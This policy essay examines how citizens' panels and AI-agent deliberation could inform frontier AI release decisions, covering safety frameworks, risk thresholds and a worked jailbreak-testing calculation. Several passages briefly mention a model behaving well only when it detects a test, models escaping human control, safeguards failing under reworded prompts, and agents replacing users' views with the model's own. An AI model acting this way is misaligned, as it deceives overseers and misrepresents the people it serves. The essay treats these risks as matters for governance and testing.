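In one study, 746 Americans tried three ways of using AI to draw up a budget policy. They rated discussing the budget directly with four AI agents 7.6 out of 10, sending an agent to discuss it for them 6.9, and telling a single AI their views and letting it write the policy 6.1. The paper reports that sending an agent closed 68 percent of the gap in satisfaction between the single AI and direct discussion. That figure comes from one questionnaire, on which sending an agent scored 0.26 above the single AI and direct discussion scored 0.38 above it. The same calculation gives 58 and 40 percent on the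 paper's other two satisfaction measures. On fairness, sending an agent closed 82 percent of the gap.

Participants generally thought their agent had represented them accurately, though one complained that theirs had been "steamrolled". These impressions do not show that the agents reached the policy the same people would have reached together, because no group in the experiment had more than one human member. Participants also changed their own budgets, by an average of 15.4 points after direct discussion and 13.9 after sending an agent. Some of that change may be noise, since people who divide a budget twice rarely give the same numbers, and the experiment had no control group that answered twice without any discussion in between.

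*HABERMOLT* (Low, Duys et al., 2026) reports a different weakness on a public website where agents deliberate while their users are away. Opinions that agents wrote from what they remembered about a user were more alike than those they wrote after interviewing the user on the topic. In one discussion, 36 of 54 opinions began with the same phrase, "Technical safety governance is". Agents with longer records of their users did no better. The comparison included only 33 opinions from interviews, but it suggests that when an agent knows little about its user's view of a subject, it substitutes the model's own view. Most people have no settled view on frontier safety, so the model's view would have a large influence on that subject.

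### Simulating the Korean panel

Simulated deliberation removes the people altogether. Jang, Min and colleagues (2026), in *From Simulated Citizens to Simulated Deliberation*, tested it against a real panel, the South Koreans who voted in 2017 to finish two half-built reactors. They built 498 agents from the records of people in the committee's first survey, giving each agent a real respondent's age, sex, province, occupation and party. The agents read summaries of both sides' arguments and debated in groups of six. The table gives the share who wanted to finish the reactors, among those who chose a side:

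| | Before information | After information | After discussion |
|---|---|---|---|
| Real panel | 57% | 59% | 59% |
| Agents, range across six models | 29–89% | 34–63% | 31–49% |
| Same agents, unable to see each other's messages | | | 28–49% |

The agents' initial opinions did not match those of the real participants, and deliberation shifted them in the wrong direction. With all six models, most agents ended up wanting to abandon the reactors. Every model could name the real result when the researchers asked directly, so the error did not come from a lack of knowledge. Renaming the plant did not correct the error.

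The last row matters most for using simulation to study deliberation. Agents that saw only their own earlier messages ended within 9 points of those that debated, so much of the apparent persuasion occurred without any exchange between agents. Agents were also less likely to change sides when the researchers attributed an argument to another participant than when they gave no source. When they presented the same argument as the agent's own earlier statement, between 81 and 93 percent switched.

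The simulated session was much thinner than the real one, which lasted three days and had experts and moderators, and a fuller simulation might come closer to the real result. But simulations would probably do worse on unfamiliar risks. Koreans had argued about nuclear power for decades, and the models had presumably learned from much of that argument, whereas hardly any text records what ordinary people think of frontier AI after several days of study. The biggest change in the real panel was that undecided people made up their minds, and a measure that counts only people who have chosen a side leaves this out. Such changes may be most of what happens when a panel considers a new technology, because many people begin with no opinion.

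Simulating a panel on AI also creates a conflict of interest, because the companies whose decisions the panel would judge train the models and shape how they talk about AI. If a simulated public approved of releasing a new model, it would be hard to tell whether the approval came from the public's views or the developer's training.

Simulation may still help organisers find arguments missing from their briefing before a real panel meets. Jang and colleagues found that their agents gave varied reasons for both sides, and nearly doubled the number of distinct reasons they offered over the course of a debate. The researchers had no record of the arguments that real Koreans made, so they could not check whether the agents had missed any.

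## How panel judgments could enter decisions on frontier models

None of the panels on AI has advised anyone on whether to release a particular model. The developer makes that decision under its own rules, so a panel could affect it only if those rules, or a law that overrides them, gave the panel's judgment a role.

### How developers decide now

After an international AI summit in Seoul in 2024, twelve companies published frontier safety frameworks. Most rely on **capability thresholds**. A company chooses a few dangers, such as biological weapons, cyberattacks and AI that speeds up AI research, and describes an ability that would make each one serious. Its staff test new models for these abilities. If a model reaches no threshold, the company can release it with ordinary safeguards. If it reaches one, the company promises stronger protection against theft and misuse before release, and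 some frameworks mention a pause if that protection is not ready.

Stelling, Murray and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks*, quote an unusually precise threshold for self-improving AI. OpenAI considers the threshold met when an improvement as large as the one between two generations of its models takes a fifth of the time it took in 2024, and that pace lasts for several months. Even this threshold measures only what a model can do and includes no estimate of how likely the model is to hurt anyone.

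*Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (Ziosi, Plueckebaum and colleagues, 2026) points out that older industries set numerical thresholds for risk. In American aviation, the chance of a failure that would prevent safe flight and landing must not exceed one in a billion per flight hour. British nuclear regulators treat a yearly risk of death above 1 in 10,000 as unacceptable and one below 1 in a million as broadly acceptable.

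Companies also let outside evaluators test their models. Ziosi and colleagues report that in many early audits the developer chose and paid the assessor, defined the scope and might have been able to veto bad results. Access is improving, and in September 2026 the heads of Anthropic and OpenAI promised independent evaluators continuing access much like an employee's. Anthropic says that since April its Long-Term Benefit Trust, which is separate from management and helps choose the company's board, can request an outside review of the company's risk reports and must approve the reviewers.

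The company still makes the decision and can also change the standard. According to *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, an analysis by the AI policy research institute GovAI, Anthropic first committed to pausing if it could not put adequate safeguards in place in time. The company substantially rewrote its framework in February 2026. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026), in force since July, has an appendix of commitments that relate to competitors. Stelling and colleagues had already warned that several companies measured their risk against that of their rivals, which could let standards fall across the industry.

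### Who chooses the acceptable risk

Stelling and colleagues at the non-profit SaferAI graded all twelve frameworks on 65 criteria adapted from industries such as nuclear power and aviation. Anthropic scored highest, at 34 percent, and Cohere lowest, at 8 percent, with a median of 18 percent. Almost every company scored zero on whether it sought outside guidance, including from the public, on how much risk to accept. Google DeepMind received 10 percent for referring to research and industry forums, which are not sources of public guidance. The consultations OpenAI and Anthropic ran on chatbot behaviour had not covered how much danger people would accept.

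No company stated what probability of harm it would accept at a given level of severity. OpenAI and xAI gave only severity thresholds, which were thousands of deaths or grave injuries or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage for OpenAI, and more than 100 deaths or over $1 billion in damage for xAI.

The grades cover only published promises, so a company whose document promises little could still be careful in practice. The scoring also involved judgment, and SaferAI had helped write the framework of G42, which came third. These problems matter less for the finding on public consultation, because a company that had consulted the public would have had good reason to mention it.

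In *AI Governance Is Being Decided Now*, Austin (2026) quotes OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, as believing that "the world should accept some bad things happening" in return for the technology's benefits. Austin objects that nobody elected Altman to make that choice. The statement also includes no number, so outsiders cannot check whether a given release is consistent with it.

The law mostly lets companies choose their own risk thresholds. In the European Union, a developer of the most capable models can show that it complies with the AI Act by signing a Code of Practice, which obliges it to submit a safety framework to the EU's AI Office. According to Ziosi and colleagues, signatories' thresholds must include a safety margin to allow for weak tests, later improvements to the model and people who get round its safeguards, but companies' thresholds often have none. In California, SB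 53 requires large developers to publish a safety framework and sets fines of up to $1 million for breaking it. Stelling and colleagues note that it is unclear what would count as breaking it.

Federal commitments in the United States are voluntary. On 29 September 2026, OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia and SpaceX signed an accord with President Trump on internal controls, audits and board oversight (Mascellino, 2026, *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*). Basu (2026), in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, summed up the terms as "Press ahead, project optimism and police yourselves." The White House was considering whether to make the accord binding, according to Open Magazine's *Super Intelligence, Safety Promises*. The companies have since agreed to hire outside safety auditors by 31 December and set January dates for control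 standards and board reviews (Stan, 2026, *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’*). Auditors can check whether a company meets a standard, but somebody still has to decide whether the standard is strict enough.

### Five possible roles

| Role | What the panel receives | What it produces | Who must respond |
|---|---|---|---|
| Setting a risk tolerance | Possible harms of different sizes, limits used in other industries, the benefits of AI and the costs of delay | The highest acceptable chance of each size of harm | The regulator or legislature that writes the rules |
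| Fixing emergency powers | Scenarios of AI incidents and the actions open to officials | Permitted actions, what triggers them and when they expire | The legislature, which has to turn them into law |
| Hearing a safety case | The developer's argument for release, a critique of it and the evaluators' findings | Unanswered questions, and advice to release, restrict or wait | The developer's board and any regulator, in writing, before release |
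| Reviewing past decisions | Records of what the developer and officials knew and did | A finding on whether they kept to the rules, and proposed changes | The developer, the regulator and the legislature |
| Judging the pace of development | Evidence on AI progress, safety research and what rivals are doing | Advice to speed up, slow down or carry on, and what would change it | Governments, acting together, and developers |

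### Setting a risk tolerance

Laypeople are better suited to judging how much danger to accept for a benefit than to the other roles, because that judgment is a question of values. Levy and Perl (2026), in *Bounding the Black Box*, propose a similar division of labour for AI in general. A public authority sets the failure rate it will accept, and specialists then test whether a system stays below it. They do not propose a lay panel, but one could advise the authority. The nearest precedent is Britain's CoRWM, whose citizens' panels ranked the criteria for managing nuclear waste while specialists scored the options.

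A panel asked to set a risk limit could fail if its members picked a number that meant little to them. The asteroid forums suggest that people respond to probabilities better when they can compare several, so organisers could ask for limits on the probability of harms of different sizes. Suppose a panel accepts a 1 in 100,000 yearly chance of an event that kills 1,000 people. If it counts every death equally, its limit for an event that kills a million should be 1,000 times lower, or 1 in 100 million. Members who gave the same limit for both events could notice and reconsider.

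A panel could also choose a limit without realising how strict it was. In the survey by Saeri and colleagues, specialists gave 18 of 24 AI risks at least a 10 percent chance of catastrophe within five years. That is about 2 percent a year, or roughly 2,000 times a limit of 1 in 100,000. The comparison is rough, because the specialists were considering the whole industry and counted some events that would cause financial losses but no deaths. But organisers should tell members that, by many specialists' estimates, such a limit could halt frontier development. The panel might want that, or it might raise the limit.

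### From a verdict to a blocked release

Suppose the panel decides that any one model should bring "no more than a 1 in 100,000 yearly chance of 1,000 deaths". Its members need to say whether this limit applies to each model or to all models together, because 20 models that each just met it would together bring a risk of about 1 in 5,000 a year. The example below uses illustrative figures and follows a single danger, in which someone uses the model to help make a biological weapon.

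| Step | Illustrative figure | Who chooses it |
|---|---|---|
| The limit | 1 in 100,000 a year | The panel |
| The margin for error | The calculated risk must be 10 times lower, at 1 in 1,000,000 | The regulator, with specialists' advice |
| Serious attempts a year to get the model's help | 10 | Security specialists |
| Extra chance that an attempt kills 1,000 people if the model helps | 1 in 10,000 | Biologists and weapons specialists |

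The calculated risk is approximately

risk = attempts × failure rate of the safeguards × extra chance that an attempt succeeds

The only unknown is the highest failure rate that the rule allows:

0.000001 = 10 × failure rate × 0.0001

failure rate = 0.001

The safeguards may therefore give way to no more than 1 serious attempt in 1,000. To find out whether they meet this standard, testers pose as attackers. If the true failure rate were exactly 1 in 1,000, the chance of getting through 3,000 test attacks without a failure would be

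0.999^3,000 ≈ 0.05

so 3,000 attacks without a failure would give 95 percent confidence that the rate is below 1 in 1,000. If even one attack succeeded, the failure rate could, at the same level of confidence, be as high as 1.6 in 1,000. The calculated risk could then be as high as 1.6 in a million, which is above the permitted 1 in a million, so **a single failure in 3,000 attacks would block release**.

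The developer could strengthen the safeguards and take a new test. It should not be allowed to keep adding attacks to the old test, because a developer that can stop whenever the results look good will sometimes pass by luck.

This would be a demanding test. Levy and Perl cite research in which small changes in wording made leading language models switch between refusing harmful requests and complying with them 5 to 20 percent of the time. In the example, a failure rate of 5 percent would mean a yearly risk of 1 in 20,000, which is five times the panel's limit even without the margin.

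### Where experts take over, and where the numbers run out

After the panel has set the limit, most of the work belongs to specialists. A vote among laypeople would not improve an estimate of how many people are trying to make a biological weapon. But two later choices, the size of the margin and the 95 percent confidence level, also involve values. Choosing 95 percent means accepting a 1 in 20 chance of passing a model whose safeguards fail at exactly the permitted rate. A panel could make both choices if somebody explained what they meant.

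The specialists' figures could be badly wrong. If the extra chance of a successful attack were 1 in 1,000 instead of 1 in 10,000, the permitted failure rate would drop to 1 in 10,000, and the test would need about 30,000 attacks without a failure. The calculation itself might also be flawed. If there were a 1 in 100 chance of a serious flaw, and the true risk in that case were 1 in 1,000, then by the formula from Ord and colleagues this possibility alone would add a risk equal to the panel's entire limit.

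Attackers also behave differently from random faults, because once one attacker finds a way past the safeguards, others can copy it. The number of attempts in a year then stops being a useful guide. Levy and Perl's method, which they demonstrate on a car's automatic braking system, treats failures as natural, random events, as aviation does, and excludes deliberate misuse.

The calculation is weakest for a model that might escape human control. There are no attackers to count and no past cases, and a model might behave well only because it detected that it was being tested. Ziosi and colleagues suggest that specialists' judgment may be needed where data are missing, but add that the limits of that judgment for frontier AI are still poorly understood.

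If specialists' estimates ran from 1 in 10 million to 1 in 1,000, a limit of 1 in 100,000 would fall inside the range, and the estimates would not show whether the model met it. The panel can help again by deciding in advance what should happen in that case. It might require the developer to prove that the model is safe, or let the developer offer the model only on its own servers, where the developer can still withdraw it. The panels on nuclear waste made a similar choice when they asked for the waste to be stored so that people could retrieve it.

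Carpenter (2026), in *We Don't Need to Wait for an AI Disaster*, is more hopeful about estimates. The American government has required insurers for years to price hypothetical terrorist attacks, and Carpenter wants it to require the same for the most severe AI risks. If several insurers priced the same scenario, a panel could at least see how much their prices differed.

### Fixing emergency powers in advance

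Suppose officials learn that criminals are using a popular model to attack hospitals. They might want to shut off the model within hours, but other hospitals and thousands of businesses may depend on it. A panel could not meet in time and would lack the knowledge to diagnose the attack, but it could have decided months earlier what officials may do. For example, it might have let them suspend a model for 72 hours if two independent evaluators agree, and required the legislature's approval for anything longer.

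The asteroid forums are the nearest precedent, because participants planned for threats that had not happened. The participants were good at foreseeing how a plan could go wrong, and a panel on AI could likewise foresee how a shutdown might fail.

The real emergency may not resemble any of the scenarios. A broad trigger such as "a serious threat" would cover more cases, but it would also let a government punish a company it disliked. Automatic expiry and a review of every use reduce this danger. No such power would work on a model whose weights people have already downloaded.

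### Hearing a safety case before release

A safety case is a structured argument, with evidence, that a system is safe enough for a stated use. Stelling and colleagues describe three arguments that developers typically rely on. Laypeople could test each one without understanding how the model works:

| Argument | The developer's claim | A question for members to press |
|---|---|---|
| Inability | The model cannot do the dangerous thing | Did the testers try as hard as a real attacker would? |
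| Control | Safeguards would stop the model from doing harm | Who tried to break the safeguards, and how often did they succeed? |
| Alignment | The model is unlikely to attempt anything harmful | Would the model behave the same way if it did not know it was in a test? |

The French panel on the Cigéo waste repository is the closest precedent, because it examined a specific project an agency wanted to build and listed conditions for going ahead. But developers release models far more often than agencies build repositories.

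Organisers could keep up by drawing a few hundred people by lottery, training them in advance and calling 15 of them for each case. But members who heard many cases might become used to the developers' way of thinking, so each person should serve for a limited time.

A company could also use a panel's approval to deflect criticism. Its witnesses would be well rehearsed, and members could miss a fault that no critic had raised. The panel should therefore have more power to delay a release than to clear one. If members found that the developer had not answered a serious question, the developer would have to answer it before going ahead. Even if members were satisfied, the developer would still have to undergo the evaluators' tests.

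### Reviewing decisions afterwards

A panel could also examine a release a year later, with less time pressure and a record of what happened. None of the technology panels has done this. The nearest precedent is the South Australian jury, which scrutinised a finished official report, but it judged a plan rather than anyone's conduct.

Hindsight could easily mislead panel members, because even a reckless release will usually look harmless a year later. Organisers could show members only what the developer knew on the day of release and ask for their judgment before telling them the outcome.

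Members also need a definite rule to compare the decision with. Stelling and colleagues found that most companies used phrases such as "may consider" or "as appropriate" about steps as serious as a pause. A company that promised only to consider pausing can carry on without breaking its promise, so a panel could criticise the promise but could not find a violation. The panel would also need a legal right to the records, because a developer has little reason to hand over evidence against itself.

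### Judging the pace of development

Polls already measure what Americans think about the speed of AI. Hendrix (2026), in *Multiple Polls Find Most Americans Think AI is Moving Too Fast*, compares five national polls from 2026, in which 55 to 77 percent said AI was moving too fast or should slow down. In a poll that Austin cites, 63 percent favoured pausing AI development and data centre construction to put safeguards in place.

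People who answer such questions do not have to say how long a pause should last, what would end it or whether it should continue if China did not pause. They also do not have to consider what patients might lose if useful medicines arrived later. A panel could be asked to work through these choices. Frazier (2026) similarly notes in *Citizens’ Assemblies in AI Governance* that polls give only broad indicators of what the public thinks of different proposals.

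Japan's 2012 poll on nuclear power is the nearest precedent, because participants chose a course for a whole industry over many years. The next government dropped the goal that ministers announced after the poll, and advice on the pace of AI would be even easier to abandon, because no single company or country controls that pace. A panel might also only ask everyone to slow down, without naming anything that a government could measure or enforce.

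### A global assembly on pace

In September 2026, Hélène Landemore, a political scientist at Yale, and Audrey Tang, Taiwan's cyber ambassador and former digital minister, proposed a global citizens' assembly independent of AI companies and national governments. Their premise is that developers say they want to slow down but cannot do it alone. Each company fears its rivals, and the American and Chinese governments fear each other.

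Landemore and Tang think this race is closer to a **stag hunt** than to the prisoner's dilemma many people describe, in which racing is the best choice whatever the rival does. In the stag hunt, named after a parable of Rousseau's, hunters can catch a stag only if all of them hold their positions. Each could leave to catch a hare, a smaller but certain meal. Hunters stay if they trust the others and otherwise go after the hare.

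With invented values, a company's results might look like this:

| | Rival slows down | Rival races |
|---|---|---|
| Company slows down | 4 | 0 |
| Company races | 3 | 2 |

Let p be the chance that the rival slows down. Slowing down is then worth 4p on average, and racing is worth 3p + 2(1 − p), or 2 + p. Slowing down is the better choice when

4p > 2 + p, or p > 2/3

If something raised the company's confidence in its rival from one half to three quarters, slowing down would become its best choice without anyone forcing it. But if racing alone were worth 5 instead of 3, racing would be worth 2 + 3p. That is more than 4p, the value of slowing down, for any possible value of p, so no amount of trust would make slowing down the better choice.

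The proposal therefore depends on whether a shared slowdown is worth more than a lead in AI. Landemore and Tang believe it is, because a temporary lead might ruin everyone, including the leader. Hendrix reports that President Trump has rejected calls for a slowdown because he believes the opposite, telling reporters that "whoever wins AI, wins".

If Landemore and Tang are right about the game, the players need verification that the others are slowing down and a witness whom every side believes. The evaluators that Anthropic and OpenAI promised to admit could provide some of the verification. The assembly would be the witness, because evaluators who work for the companies and judge them by the companies' own thresholds could not reassure a rival company, let alone a rival government.

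In *Why picking citizens at random could be the best way to govern*, Landemore, Sorota and Tang (2023) argued for choosing people by lottery to help govern AI. Democracy Without Borders carries an earlier suggestion, from Landemore and the philosopher John Tasioulas, that a worldwide citizens' assembly should replace OpenAI's appointed board members or sit beside them. Patel and Wilson (2025), in *Could a Global Citizens' Assembly Rebalance the Nationalist AI Arms Race?*, noted that organisers were already setting up a global assembly, though with climate as its first subject. The campaign Citizens' Track on AI now wants international talks on AI to include community assemblies and global deliberation.

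Two United Nations bodies could supply such an assembly with evidence or receive its report. One is a scientific panel on AI, and the other is a forum where governments discuss how to govern AI. The General Assembly created both in August 2025, according to *Can the United Nations Help Slow the AI Race?* (Stokel-Walker, 2026).

### Objections and replies

The most obvious objection is that an assembly would take too long. Citizens' assemblies take almost a year on average, even without recruiting people from every country. *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), signed by 1,386 employees of AI companies, says that the leading companies believe they could be close to automating AI research. It asks the American government to support work on tools for deliberately slowing it.

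In *How To Give Everyday People A Say In AI Governance* (August 2026), Landemore proposes a plan in three stages. First, AI models would question enormous numbers of people through existing chatbots and produce a draft statement within months. Smaller groups would then discuss the draft online with AI facilitators. Finally, national assemblies, and referendums where possible, would lead to a global assembly that could change or replace the earlier results. The draft would serve as a fallback if time ran out.

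The fast stage would survey chatbot users who had heard no witnesses, so it would lack most of what makes a panel's judgment valuable. Landemore concedes that the fast stage would have limited legitimacy, and cites a comparison of 25 AI models by The Economist in which the models often showed more extreme values than the average person in 88 countries. A more modest way to save time is to use existing assemblies. Connected by Data's *OpenGovHub discussion* (2024) lists a commissioning body that would pay them to take up questions about AI and provide the experts.

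Secrecy is a harder problem. Much of the evidence about pace concerns unreleased models, and companies and governments guard it closely. Some of it, such as the details of a test on biological weapons, would help an attacker if it leaked. Panel members could still judge from a summary. In the worked example, they would need to know how many of the 3,000 attacks succeeded but not how the successful ones worked. They would depend on the summary's writers, who must therefore not answer to the companies. Ziosi and colleagues list several ways to arrange this, including pooled funding, rotating auditors from a regulator's list, and a legal right to publish critical findings.

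Whoever chose the briefing experts would also have great influence. The citizens in Lausanne heard no session on loss of control and proposed no rule about it. Washington and Beijing would be suspicious of a global assembly whichever experts it heard. The organisers could let opposing sides choose equal numbers of witnesses and let members call others, much as the South Korean committee gave each side its own chapter of the sourcebook. But equal time does not guarantee accuracy, because one side may have much better evidence.

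The assembly could also come to serve its funders. Landemore asks the heads of Anthropic, OpenAI and Meta to support the process with their companies' money and platforms, and wants the United Nations to ensure that the companies don't end up owning it. Companies could limit a global consultation to questions about how their products behave, as they did with their own exercises in 2023. It would be safer for companies to pay into a common fund and for an independent body to write the questions.

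Governments could interfere too. A member from a country that punishes dissent might vote as officials wished, and people elsewhere would doubt the vote even if it was honest. Secret ballots would help with the voting, but not with what members were willing to say in discussion.

Finally, the most powerful states could ignore the result. Landemore compares it to the Universal Declaration of Human Rights, which no court can enforce but which governments and campaigners have cited for decades. She admits that many signatories violate the declaration daily. She suggests that countries that refused to take part could lose access to joint safety research and to favourable arrangements for buying chips. This might persuade a small country, but it would have little effect on the United States, whose companies design the most advanced AI chips and whose government controls their export.

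An assembly could not discover a secret training run, which would take inspectors with access to data centres. It could give those inspectors a limit that no company or government had written for itself. Such a limit would be useful to governments that wanted to slow down together but did not trust each other's standards, though it would not persuade a government that expected to win the AI race.
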